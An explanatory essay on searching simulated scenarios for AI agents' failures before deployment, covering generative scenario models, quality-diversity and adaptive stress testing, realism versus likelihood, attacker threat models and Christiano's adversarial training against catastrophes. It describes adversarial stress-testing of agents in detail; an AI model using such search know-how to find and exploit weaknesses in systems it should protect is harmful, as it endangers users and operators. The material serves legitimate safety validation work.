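# Realistic or worst-case: which failures to search for before an AI agent meets new conditions

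## How generated scenarios are used to find an agent's failures

Failure search is automated testing that looks through simulated scenarios for ones in which an agent (a robot, a driverless car, a game player, or a language model that uses tools) breaks a stated requirement. A scenario is everything outside the agent that a test sets, including the surroundings, other people or machines, disturbances, and instructions. Developers search in simulation because real trials are slow, sometimes dangerous, and too few to cover the variety of situations an agent will meet. Many take their scenarios from a generative model, a program that has learned from recorded or human-made examples to produce new ones of the same kind. This keeps the tests realistic, but the search cannot find failures in scenarios the model cannot produce, and people who test agents disagree about how much this limitation matters.

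Nikolaidis's review of his group's work on testing robots, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), describes a robot arm that helps someone steam vegetables. The user empties the boiling water into a nearby sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. Several people try the system in a user study, and it works every time. The robot then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user gets distracted and leaves the boiling water in the pot. The robot lifts the pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of the force its joints can exert, and drops it.

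The story is invented, but it shows why more volunteers would not have helped. The arm could presumably have carried a full pot a short way, or an empty one a long way. The accident required both a full pot and a long distance, and any additional volunteers would have cooked in the same kitchen.

### What a search can look for

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, supply a definition that fits the kitchen with little change. Let x stand for a scenario and f(x) for the course of events when a simulator runs the agent in x. A requirement, written ψ, divides courses of events into those that satisfy it and those that break it. For the robot, ψ might be that no pot falls while it holds hot liquid. The failure set F contains every scenario x for which f(x) breaks ψ. The tester treats the agent as a black box,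 feeding scenarios in and recording what comes out, with no need to understand the machinery between. (Formal verification tries instead to prove that F is empty, and has trouble scaling to large systems.)

A search can have one of three goals. The first is falsification, which means finding any x in F. A single arrangement of pot, stove and water is enough. The developer then knows that a weakness exists, but not how often it will matter.

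Most-likely failure analysis also needs a model p(x) of how probable each scenario is, which experts can write down or a program can learn from data. The goal is then to find the failure scenario in F with the highest p(x). Methods that weight the search by likelihood are suited to this.

Failure probability estimation asks for a single number:

P_fail = E[ 1{x ∈ F} ], with x drawn from p.

The bracket equals 1 when the scenario is a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of scenarios, weighted by p, in which the agent fails. Corso and colleagues consider this number important for acceptance and certification. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains the same three goals for a wider audience, and *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, is a textbook that covers falsification and failure probability.

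The estimate of P_fail and the most likely failure both depend on where p comes from. Suppose the developer learns p from records that contain no kitchen with the stove more than two metres from the sink, but one home in twenty has such a kitchen, and users there forget the water at one meal in 500. The robot will then drop a boiling pot about once in 10,000 meals across all homes, but the estimate of P_fail from this cause will stay at zero however many scenarios the developer samples. The dropped pot cannot be identified as the most likely failure either, because p gives it no probability. Falsification is defined without p, but it will also miss the distant stove if its scenarios come from a generator that learned from the same records.

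### How a search moves through a generator

A common kind of generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into examples, and the other learns to distinguish those examples from real ones. The first improves until its examples are hard to tell from real ones. The tester keeps this first network, G, which takes a short list of numbers called a latent vector, z, and outputs a scenario, x = G(z). Small changes in z usually produce small changes in x.

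A search through the latent space then runs in a loop. The program picks a vector z, the generator turns it into a kitchen, the simulator runs the robot in that kitchen, and a score records how badly the run went. The program then changes z in the direction that seems to make the score worse for the robot, and repeats. Because the program changes only z, it can move a stove only indirectly, and whatever else the generator has learned to associate with the stove changes too.

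The early test cases were video games. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, searched a GAN in this way for levels of Super Mario Bros with chosen properties. Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a GAN on 15 original levels. It turned a latent vector of 32 numbers into a 17 × 64 × 64 output, with one number for each of 17 tile types at each square of a grid, and they cropped a playable scene from this output. They wanted a wide range of playable levels, so their score rewarded the share of a level that a game-playing program could complete. The same loop would search for failures if the score rewarded poor performance instead.

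Their method is a form of quality-diversity search, which returns a collection of good solutions that differ in chosen ways. Nikolaidis illustrates it with the kitchen example. The tester picks measures, which are the features she wants to vary across scenarios. Here they are how rationally the user behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. These two measures form a grid, called the archive, and each cell holds at most one scenario. A careful user with a nearby stove belongs in one corner, and a distracted user with a distant stove in another. The program starts with random scenarios and files each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes its parameters slightly, simulates the result, and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty, the program stores the new scenario there. If it is occupied, the program keeps the scenario in which the robot did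 worse. For example, if the stored scenario scores 0.4 for badness because the robot took too long, a new one scoring 0.9 because the robot dropped the pot would replace it, while one scoring 0.3 would be discarded. After thousands of rounds, the archive shows how the robot fails across different kinds of kitchen and user.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) studies a robot arm that guesses which bottle a person with a joystick wants and helps them reach it. The worst scenario is easy to find but of little use, because it is a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way. Random sampling rarely produces arrangements with everything very close together or very far apart, because the distances between uniformly scattered objects bunch around the average. The archive search found a failure that surprised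 Fontaine and Nikolaidis. With two bottles in a column in front of the arm, the robot never reached the right one, even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly. They reproduced some of the discovered scenarios on a real arm.

In the Mario experiment, the archive sorted levels by number of enemies and number of raised tiles into 151 × 26 cells. After 10,000 evaluations, random sampling of the latent space had filled 11.1 per cent of the cells and the best quality-diversity method 21.5 per cent. According to Fontaine and colleagues, random sampling filled fewer cells because it draws from the distribution used to train the GAN, so its levels resemble the training levels, which cover a small part of the grid.

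GANs learn what things look like but are bad at logic, a weakness that matters more for robots than for pictures. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, ran into this problem when they generated kitchens for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. (Research on the game has often used only a handful of kitchens; *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses five fixed layouts.) They trained a GAN on versions of 77 levels from the commercial games, expanded to 308 by mirroring. Most of the kitchens it generated were impossible to cook in. Some had no pot, and others had a wall between the cook and the serving counter.

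A repair step then makes the GAN's kitchen workable. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimiser that must choose whole-number quantities under linear constraints, looks for the set of edits with the lowest total penalty. The repaired kitchen must have exactly one human and one robot, one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points, and a clear path to all of them. Moving an object one step adds a penalty of 1 and deleting it adds 20, so the optimiser moves a misplaced pot where it can and keeps the kitchen close to the GAN's original layout.

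A search for kitchens in which the team did badly exposed faults in both the simulated human and the robot, which was the agent under test. In one kitchen, the human fetched an onion just as the robot filled the last space in the pot, then stood waiting at the pot, in the robot's way. The fault lay in the hand-written rules for the human, which did not cover this case. The robot was at fault in another kitchen, where the two got stuck in a narrow corridor. It misread a random backward step by the human as a sign of where the human wanted to go, and failed to make room.

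### What a generator can produce

The support of a generator is the set of scenarios it can produce. This definition needs some care when the generator is learned.

The Mario GAN draws its latent vectors from a 32-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which gives every vector some density, so no input is strictly ruled out. The network turns those 32 numbers into 69,632, but a network of the usual kind can cover a surface of at most 32 dimensions in that larger space, so it misses nearly every possible output. Rounding the outputs to tiles leaves them almost as sparse, because the number of possible layouts is still enormous. For example, an Overcooked grid of 15 by 10 squares with eight kinds of object allows 8^150, or about 2.9 × 10^135, layouts before any constraints are imposed. Read strictly, the support of such a generator, meaning the set of scenarios it can produce, is therefore a negligible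 fraction of what is possible. Other generators add a little random noise to each output, which gives every scenario some positive density, so their support includes every scenario.

In practice, "support" means the scenarios a generator produces with more than negligible probability, and someone has to decide what counts as negligible. They can set a minimum density for the scenario, or accept only latent vectors within a certain distance of where the training vectors lay. Both are harder than they look. If a latent vector consists of 32 independent standard Gaussian numbers, for example, its squared length averages 32 with a standard deviation of 8, so nearly all training vectors have a length between 4 and 7. The vector of all zeros has the highest density, but training vectors are almost never near it.

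Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, describes the problem in general terms. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly all have about the same length, but a vector can have that length and still look nothing like a random draw. If the vector is an image, requiring the right length only adjusts its contrast. Requiring a minimum probability density is also a problem, because densities change when the same quantity is measured on a different scale.

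To test driverless cars, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searched the latent space of a traffic model for crashes, with a penalty on unlikely latent vectors. The model had learned from recorded traffic without collisions, and when the penalty was large, they found it difficult to make any car hit the one under test. They therefore relaxed the penalty for whichever car was closest to crashing, which let the search reach less likely behaviour. The cars' movements stayed physically possible because a separate formula for vehicle motion converted the model's output into paths.

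Repair can also change a test's support, since a repaired kitchen may be one the GAN would never have generated. The support therefore depends on the generator, any repair, and any limits on the search. In a hand-written scenario space, the limits are easy to see. Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed their bottles in a patch of table 25 by 20 centimetres, within the arm's reach, so a bottle a metre away was clearly outside the test. When a generator learns from examples, no one writes such limits down. If the records happen to lack distant stoves, the scenarios will be limited accordingly, and the developer may not know it.

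### Valid, feasible, realistic, likely

A developer told about a failure in a strange scenario may raise four different objections, which people often confuse with one another.

The scenario may be invalid, meaning that there is no right way for the agent to act in it. For example, a kitchen without a pot cannot test whether a robot can put the pot on the stove. Generated tests include enough invalid scenarios that researchers have studied them as a separate problem. Whether a scenario is valid can depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Nikolaidis wants to exclude scenarios in which the robot's arm cannot reach the pot. But if the robot may decline the job and call the user over, then doing so is the right response, and the scenario is a fair test of whether the robot does it.

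Even a valid scenario can be infeasible, meaning that no agent could have avoided the failure. If a shelf collapses onto the pot while the robot is lifting it, we learn little about the robot from the spill. After their search finds a crash, Rempe and colleagues check for this with a second optimisation, which keeps the other cars on their paths and looks for a path that would let the tested car avoid the crash. If it finds none, as when several cars squeeze the tested one from all sides, they discard the scenario. The optimisation found such a path for 86.8 per cent of the crashes involving their rule-based driving program. The other 13.2 per cent may also have been avoidable, since the optimisation can miss a path and favours driving that the traffic model considers likely. Feasibility also depends on which parts of the system are held fixed. The arm in Nikolaidis's kitchen could not carry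 a full pot to a distant stove, but with better software the same arm could have avoided the accident by detecting the weight and putting the pot down.

A scenario is realistic if it resembles what people have recorded or expect to see. Theis calls something realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given distribution, so the answer depends on the distribution. A scanned handwritten digit, for example, is a plausible sample of handwritten digits but a poor sample of photographs. The Overcooked work shows that a scenario can be valid and feasible without being realistic. When Fontaine and colleagues fed random tiles into the repair program, every resulting kitchen was workable, but all were cluttered and disorganised, and none looked like a human's design. A version that searched directly over tiles produced kitchens that had empty rooms and lacked the partial symmetry of the originals.

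The simulated people in a scenario need to be realistic, as does the physical layout. Fontaine and colleagues tested 12 of their generated kitchens with 27 human players. As the simulation had predicted, players and robot were busy at the same time for more of the task in the kitchens that the search had identified as good for teamwork. Time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because real players quickly gave way to the robot, which the simulated human had not done.

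Likelihood, finally, is how often something happens in use, and it is easy to confuse with realism. Theis has an example with coins. Toss a coin that is very slightly biased towards heads many times over. The most probable single sequence is all heads, and anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Its probability is as high as a sequence's can be, yet it does not look like a sample. He proposes to score realism by the formula

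U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. With a fair coin and N tosses, −log P(x) is N bits for every sequence. A jumbled sequence needs a program about N bits long, so U is near zero. All heads needs only a very short program, so U is large and marks the sequence as suspect. No computer can calculate K in general, so this is a standard to aim at and not a tool. A later paper, *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), builds on the same idea of a critic that scores how untypical a sample is. Theis adds a warning that bears directly on failure search. It is much harder to build a realism score that survives optimisation than one that spots known defects, because the optimiser will find whatever unrealistic examples the score fails to penalise.

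The likelihood of a kitchen scenario also depends on how broadly the scenario is defined. Any exact arrangement, specifying the pot's position to the millimetre and the amount of water in it, has almost no chance of occurring. Only classes of scenario have useful frequencies, such as "stove more than two metres away, water still in the pot", and someone has to choose where a class begins and ends. The number of accidents also depends on how many robots are in use. If the accident happens once in 10,000 meals and 10,000 homes use the robot for one meal a day, about one pot falls per day on average.

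### When deployment departs from the records

None of this helps a developer decide what to do about a scenario that is off-support, meaning that the generator can't produce it. Such a scenario may be nonsense, like a stove on the ceiling. It may be possible but missing from the records, like the boiling pot and the distant stove. Or it may have been rare when someone collected the data but have become common since, as would happen if builders started putting stoves on kitchen islands. The generator leaves out all three, so the developer can't tell from a scenario's absence which kind it is.

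Deployment can differ from past data because conditions change. Households remodel, buy heavier pots, and grow older and more forgetful. Nobody intends these changes to trouble the robot, and they happen at the same pace whether or not it has a weakness. New records will eventually show them, but many meals may pass first.

A real adversary picks a scenario because the agent fails in it. (Corso and colleagues use "adversary" for the part of the test that chooses disturbances, without implying ill will.) Suppose a tenant learns that the robot drops full pots at long reach and wants to claim compensation. The scenario's probability now depends on F itself, and once the trick is known, the scenario can go from almost never happening to happening every week. The frequency in earlier records, though accurate at the time, is then a poor guide to how often it will happen.

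A new use can change the robot's job, as when the owner asks it to move a pan of frying oil or a care home buys one. A generator that learned from people steaming vegetables won't produce scenarios with frying pans. The requirement may also need to change. "No pot falls while it holds hot liquid" covers the oil, but not a resident who reaches for the handle while the robot is lifting. The developer often has some warning of a new use, since she may have decided to sell to care homes herself, but she is unlikely to have warning of a tenant's scheme.

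Suppose two searches finish in the week before the kitchen robot goes on sale. One kept to the generator's usual range and found no dropped pots. The other moved pots, stoves and people freely and found forty. Some of those forty scenarios make no sense, and in some no robot could have saved the pot, but in several the only strange thing is a stove further from the sink than any in the records. The developer has time to fix a few, and must decide which of them should count against the robot.

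## The case for counting only failures that deployment could plausibly produce

On one view, a failure should count against the robot only if deployment could plausibly produce it, and the developer should fix the most likely and most harmful failures first. People who hold this view accept that a robot may fail in strange scenarios, but they object that such failures are too easy to find. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many fields a search can almost always find a failure. They give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. Every car on the market fails that test, so the result cannot help anyone choose between two cars or decide whether one is ready for sale.

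A feasibility check would exclude the swerving car, since no driver could have avoided it. But the argument also covers failures that a better agent would have avoided. Suppose the kitchen robot spills the water when the lights fail, the handle is greasy and a cat jumps onto the arm, all within a second. A more careful robot might have put the pot down in time, but building it could take a month that could instead go to fixing a fault that troubles users every week. To prevent as much harm as possible, a developer should multiply the probability of each scenario by the harm it does, add up the results for all the scenarios that each repair would fix, and start with the repair that has the largest total.

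Lee and colleagues add that in fields such as driving, nobody can eliminate failures because the surroundings are too unpredictable. Testers therefore have to ask how likely failures are, as well as whether any exist. Asking about likelihood puts the burden of proof on whoever reports a strange failure. The forty dropped pots from the unrestricted search count for little until someone gives a reason to think that kitchens like the ones in that search exist.

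### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues built this view into a search method, adaptive stress testing. It treats the environment as an adversary. At each time step, the search chooses a disturbance, x_t, which might be a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. The system under test responds, the simulator moves to a new state, s_t+1, and the search chooses again. A probability model, p(x_t | s_t), gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the current state. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

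maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), where the state s_T is a failure.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no computer can try them all. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward is

- R_E, if the run ends in failure;
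- −d, if the run ends without one;
- log p(x_t | s_t), at every step before the end.

R_E is a constant that testers usually set to zero, and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximise.

Suppose a search can make a pedestrian collide with a car in two ways. In one, she makes a single wild lunge with a probability of one in a million. In the other, she takes three slightly careless steps, each with a probability of one in 50, for a combined probability of one in 125,000. If each collision is scored by the natural logarithm of its probability, ignoring the ordinary steps, the lunge scores −13.8 and the careless steps score −11.7, so the search ranks the careless steps higher. But if the penalty for missing were simply the distance in metres, a run in which she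 walks normally and passes two metres from the car would score −2, higher than either collision. The tester therefore has to make the penalty large enough that any failure outscores any near miss.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for the likeliest near mid-air collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft, and reported the results to the development team. They also used a version that runs two simulators in parallel to look for likely scenarios in which the new system fails and its predecessor does not. This version suits the case for plausible failures especially well, because an aviation authority has no reason to prefer either system based on a scenario in which both fail.

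By this argument, a search should weigh failures by both likelihood and harm, but the standard reward ignores harm. A scrape and a fatal crash both receive R_E, and once the search has found any failure, it spends the rest of its effort looking for more probable versions of that failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward so that both severity and likelihood guide the search. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search used in earlier work, so the failure that tree search returned as most likely was only the most likely one it had found.

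### The failure distribution

The single most likely failure is a weak basis for deciding what to fix. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that adaptive stress testing tends to converge on one kind of failure, and that with enough training its best results are all minor variations of one another. The probability density it gives for a particular sequence also leaves out all the similar sequences that end in failure. Because that density is usually tiny, it may be misread as evidence that the system is very safe.

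The developer would learn more from the failure distribution, which describes how scenarios are distributed among the failures alone. In the notation used earlier,

p(x | failure) = 1{x ∈ F} p(x) / P_fail.

The formula removes every scenario in which the agent succeeds and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to 1. Suppose a robot spills water by catching the tap at 8 meals in 100,000 and by losing its grip at 2 in 100,000, and never fails in any other way. Catching the tap then makes up 80 per cent of the failure distribution, and losing its grip makes up 20 per cent. Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely scenario in this distribution.

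The obvious way to sample it is to draw scenarios from p and keep the failures, but this takes many runs when failures are rare. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas et al., 2025) gives the relative error of a failure probability estimated from N such runs as √((1 − P_fail) / (N × P_fail)). For an error of 10 per cent, a tester needs about a million runs if the agent fails once in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it fails once in a billion. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws scenarios from another distribution, q, in which failures are common, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the bias. Kruse and colleagues note that this works only if the support of q contains the whole failure region. Even a perfect q can't make up for a gap in p, because a scenario with p(x) = 0 gets a weight of zero.

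*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to sample the failure distribution directly. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into examples by removing the noise a little at a time. The program first draws disturbances from p, simulates them, and scores how far each run was from failing. It sets a threshold that a fixed share of the runs, usually the worst half, fall below. The diffusion model trains on those runs and their scores, so that it can generate runs with a given score. The program then uses the model to generate runs with scores between the threshold and outright failure, simulates them, adds the results to its data, and lowers the threshold. It repeats this until the threshold reaches failure.

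Delecki and colleagues compared the diffusion method with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to the runs that came closest to failing. The test systems included a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down on a pad and an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system. To check the samples, they drew from p until they had about 1,000 true failures of each system. For the lander this took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, while the diffusion method was limited to 100,000 simulations.

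| Method | Lander: coverage | Lander: runs that failed | F-16: coverage | F-16: runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 0.876 | 66.7% | 0.981 | 68.7% |
| Cross-entropy method | – | 0% | 0.341 | 42.4% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.031 | 91.2% | 0.002 | 41.0% |

Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated sample nearby. Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss the pad in nine out of ten runs, but almost always in the same way. The diffusion model produced failures that were distributed much like the true ones.

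"True" here means true under p, which Delecki and colleagues chose. They gave the lander's sensors random errors that averaged zero, so errors in opposite directions tended to cancel out. The generated failures fell into two groups, and in each the lander's readings of its position and orientation seemed to be off by a constant amount. Random errors are rarely all in the same direction, and the lander missed the pad in only about 6 of every 10 million landings. But a sensor mounted slightly crooked is off by a constant amount on every landing. The method found the failure, but its frequency under p would mislead anyone whose sensors can slip out of position. Lipkis and Agogino similarly warn that, in ordinary random sampling, neglecting a small correlation between time steps can hide a real type of failure.

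### Keeping simulated traffic realistic

Nobody can write a formula for how other drivers behave, so driving researchers learn p from recordings. STRIVE, an early example by Rempe and colleagues, first produced a crash and then checked whether the tested car could have avoided it.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes that check in the search. Its traffic model predicts a car's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Each possible movement, or token, combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, for 3,969 tokens in all. Twice a second, the search takes the 20 tokens to which the model gives the highest probability for one nearby car, and picks the one that brings that car closest to the car under test. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the tested car could still escape. Any token that would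 make a crash unavoidable gets a penalty so large that the search picks it only if all 20 tokens would make a crash unavoidable.

SaFeR was tested on 1,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data. When the tested car simply replayed its recorded path, 76.1 per cent of the scenarios ended in a collision. When a driving program that could react took over, it got through 86.5 per cent. A rival method, ADV-BMT, caused collisions in 91.5 per cent of scenes, but the driving program got through only 32.4 per cent of them. Without its feasibility limit, SaFeR fell between the two, with collisions in 82.7 per cent and the driving program getting through 52.7 per cent. On a second set of recordings, nuPlan, the full system caused collisions in 75.7 per cent, and the driving program got through 80.1 per cent. Any scenario the program got through was clearly avoidable, but where it crashed, the scenario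 may have been impossible or the program may have driven badly, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

The collision rate depends heavily on how many tokens the search may consider. It was 20.3 per cent with 10 tokens, 76.1 with 20, and 80.5 with 100. At 50 tokens, the gap between the generated speeds and the recorded ones was three times as large as at 20. Cui and colleagues chose 20 because it gave many collisions while the driving still resembled the recordings. That is a reasonable compromise for a test generator, but it doesn't show where plausible driving ends. A developer who had stopped at 10 would have found far fewer collisions on the same roads and been much more reassured.

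The limit also applies to each choice separately. If a car makes ten choices in five seconds, each a tenth as likely as the most common one, the whole path is ten billion times less likely than the most common path. Adaptive stress testing would account for this because it adds up the logarithms over the whole run.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, let the tester decide how realistic the traffic should be. Their system, SAGE, starts from one pretrained traffic model and trains two versions of it, one leaning towards collisions and the other towards natural driving. In both, a path that breaks the rules of the map, for example by leaving the road, always ranks below one that keeps to them. At test time, SAGE mixes the internal weights of the two networks:

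θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_real + λ θ_adv.

The tester can move λ from 0 to 1 without retraining. Averaging two networks usually produces one that works badly, but these two share a starting point and had related training, and Nie and colleagues found that mixtures of them also performed well.

Against cars that replayed their recorded paths, SAGE caused collisions in 16.3 per cent of scenes at its most natural setting, 50.4 per cent at the middle setting and 76.2 per cent at the most aggressive. Its penalty for unnatural behaviour rose from 0.33 to 0.48 and then 1.43. CAT, an earlier method, caused collisions in 94.9 per cent of scenes, with a penalty of 8.94. A driving policy that could react collided less often, in 11.2, 13.7 and 28.4 per cent of scenes at the same three SAGE settings, so most of the extra collisions at the middle setting happened because the replayed cars could not get out of the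 way. Training against SAGE also reduced crashes. In scenes generated by CAT, a policy trained this way crashed 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for one trained on unmodified recordings.

Nie and colleagues say that training needs realistic scenarios, while stress tests may need extreme ones. They show that a tester can produce cases outside the usual distribution by pushing the mixture past its aggressive end. So even researchers who work hard on realism think the right amount of it depends on the purpose.

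### What a real attacker would do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a related argument about security. Researchers had discovered that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a program mislabel it, and dozens of papers then proposed defences. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker receives a random image from the data and may make any change to it below a small size limit. Under these rules, a defence does well if few images have a permitted change that causes an error.

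Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow such rules and found no convincing example. The usual example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a driverless car. Altering the sign takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software, while anyone can knock the sign over, and that works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Malware writers can rewrite their programs completely as long as they still work.

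They conclude that security research should state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and should give at least one realistic example in which those assumptions hold. They accept that researchers should also think about future threats, but want them to favour situations that resemble real ones.

This supports the demand for plausibility but undermines the use of recorded data to measure it. Spammers design their images from scratch to get past filters, so the results need not look like a random draw from anyone's photographs. Such an attack is plausible because it is cheap and somebody gains from it. The tenant who wants compensation from the maker of the kitchen robot can leave the water in the pot and put the robot's pot stand at the far end of the room. This costs nothing and requires no technical skill. By Gilmer and colleagues' standard, it is a realistic threat even if no user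 in the records has done it.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose the search finds two failures under the test prior, the scenario probabilities that the developer used in testing. In failure A, the robot catches the pot on the tap of an ordinary kitchen and spills hot water. In failure B, it drops the boiling pot at long reach. Under the prior, A happens at one meal in 10,000 and B at one in a billion. If 10,000 homes each use the robot for one meal a day, A will happen about once a day and B about once in 274 years, so anyone would fix A first.

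The robot then goes on sale in a region where some homes have distant stoves. In those homes, B happens at one meal in 100, rather than the one in 500 assumed earlier, because people who face a long walk to the sink leave the water in more often. B is now 100 times more likely than A in these kitchens, although it was 100,000 times less likely before.

The robot has not changed. The prior's one in a billion came from multiplying a one in ten million chance that a home has a distant stove by a one in 100 chance of an accident if it does. The prior was right about the accident rate but badly wrong about how many homes have a distant stove. Across all homes, B becomes more common than A once more than one home in 100 has a distant stove. If a dropped pot does ten times as much harm as a spill, B deserves priority once about one home in 1,000 has one.

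None of the methods above would have warned the developer. If we treat each failure as a single sequence of disturbances, adaptive stress testing scores A at −9.2 and B at −20.7, so it returns A. Even a perfect sampler of the failure distribution would produce B only about once in 100,000 samples, because it would reproduce the mistaken prior. If one home in twenty has a distant stove, B should make up five samples in every six.

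Defenders of realistic search can reasonably reply that the developer should correct the prior, widening it before release with more varied examples and updating it afterwards with records from real use. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, do something like this for driving. Everyday driving logs contain hardly any crashes, so they went through about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and extracted 144 usable scenarios. They used these to train a scoring program to recognise dangerous driving, and added the program to two existing scenario generators. Across seven kinds of test, the average success rate of driving policies trained on the new scenarios rose from 36.8 to 40.4 per cent for one generator and from 39.8 to 42.8 for the other. However, the crash footage affected only the choice of scenarios. For each scene, a predictor trained beforehand still generated 32 possible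 paths for the dangerous car, and the scoring program picked among them, so the system could not produce manoeuvres that the predictor could not generate. Generators trained on web-scale video may widen the range of possible paths.

The reply works well for the distant stove if the developer knows what to look for. If one home in 100 has such a stove, a random survey of 300 kitchens has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But someone has to think of measuring the distance from the stove to the sink, and in this example the developer has a reason to do so only because a search that ignored the prior found the dropped pots.

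The developer also needs to know how common the new scenarios are. The 144 crashes show what accidents look like but not how often each kind happens, because Stoler and colleagues picked them for clear footage and avoidable collisions. Without frequencies, she can't rank the failures by expected harm, which was the reason for using a prior.

Updating the prior after release takes time. If 500 of the 10,000 homes have distant stoves, about five pots fall every day. If a developer updates the prior every three months, about 450 pots would fall between updates, although complaints would presumably reach her sooner.

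The reply is weakest against people who adapt. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if an attacker chooses a method without regard to the defender's model, the attacks follow a fixed distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If the method depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Once the developer has corrected the long reach and added the tenant's kitchen to her records, the tenant can look for whatever the repaired robot does badly.

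## The case for counting failures however unlikely the scenario looks

People who want to count every failure, however unlikely the scenario looks, argue from cases like the tenant's trick with the pot stand. People may do something more often than past records suggest once they benefit from it, and a new owner may ask the robot to do things no previous owner did. If a search finds that the robot drops a full pot at long reach, these people count the failure against it before anyone has surveyed the kitchens.

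Their second argument is about harm. If one failure is bad enough to outweigh a very large number of successes, the developer needs to know about very small probabilities. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth selling only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident of that from test drives alone, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. If it can't afford to, it has to estimate the accident rate from a model of the world, and such models are least reliable for rare events.

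Critics often call the scenarios behind these arguments far-fetched, and the right reply depends on why the tester took the scenario seriously. If somebody is looking for failures, the share of scenarios that are bad hardly matters, because one is enough if they can find it. Otherwise, the tester may still worry about how many odd things could go wrong. If a hundred unrelated kinds of accident each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one will happen is almost one in ten. This second argument depends on frequencies, though, so better estimates could settle it.

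A researcher may also assume the worst because a solution to the hardest version of a problem covers the easier versions too. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages interest nobody. Assuming the worst is a sensible way to design a system, but it doesn't show that a particular failure should delay a product. The only reason to ignore past frequency altogether is that someone is looking for failures.

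### Events that must not happen once

*Learning with catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes what a worst-case guarantee would involve. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a driverless car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his setup, an agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, a judge can label any transcript as catastrophic, including a made-up one. Christiano measures the agent's performance by the probability of a catastrophe in real use and the reward the agent earns if there is none.

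In the ideal version of the method, a program searches every possible environment before each real episode. If it finds one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent trains on that transcript with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the agent learns competently. But the search is exponential, so nobody can run it. The practical version trains a second program, the adversary, to play the environment. The agent and adversary play N games before each real episode, and if the adversary wins any of them, the agent trains on that game and they start again.

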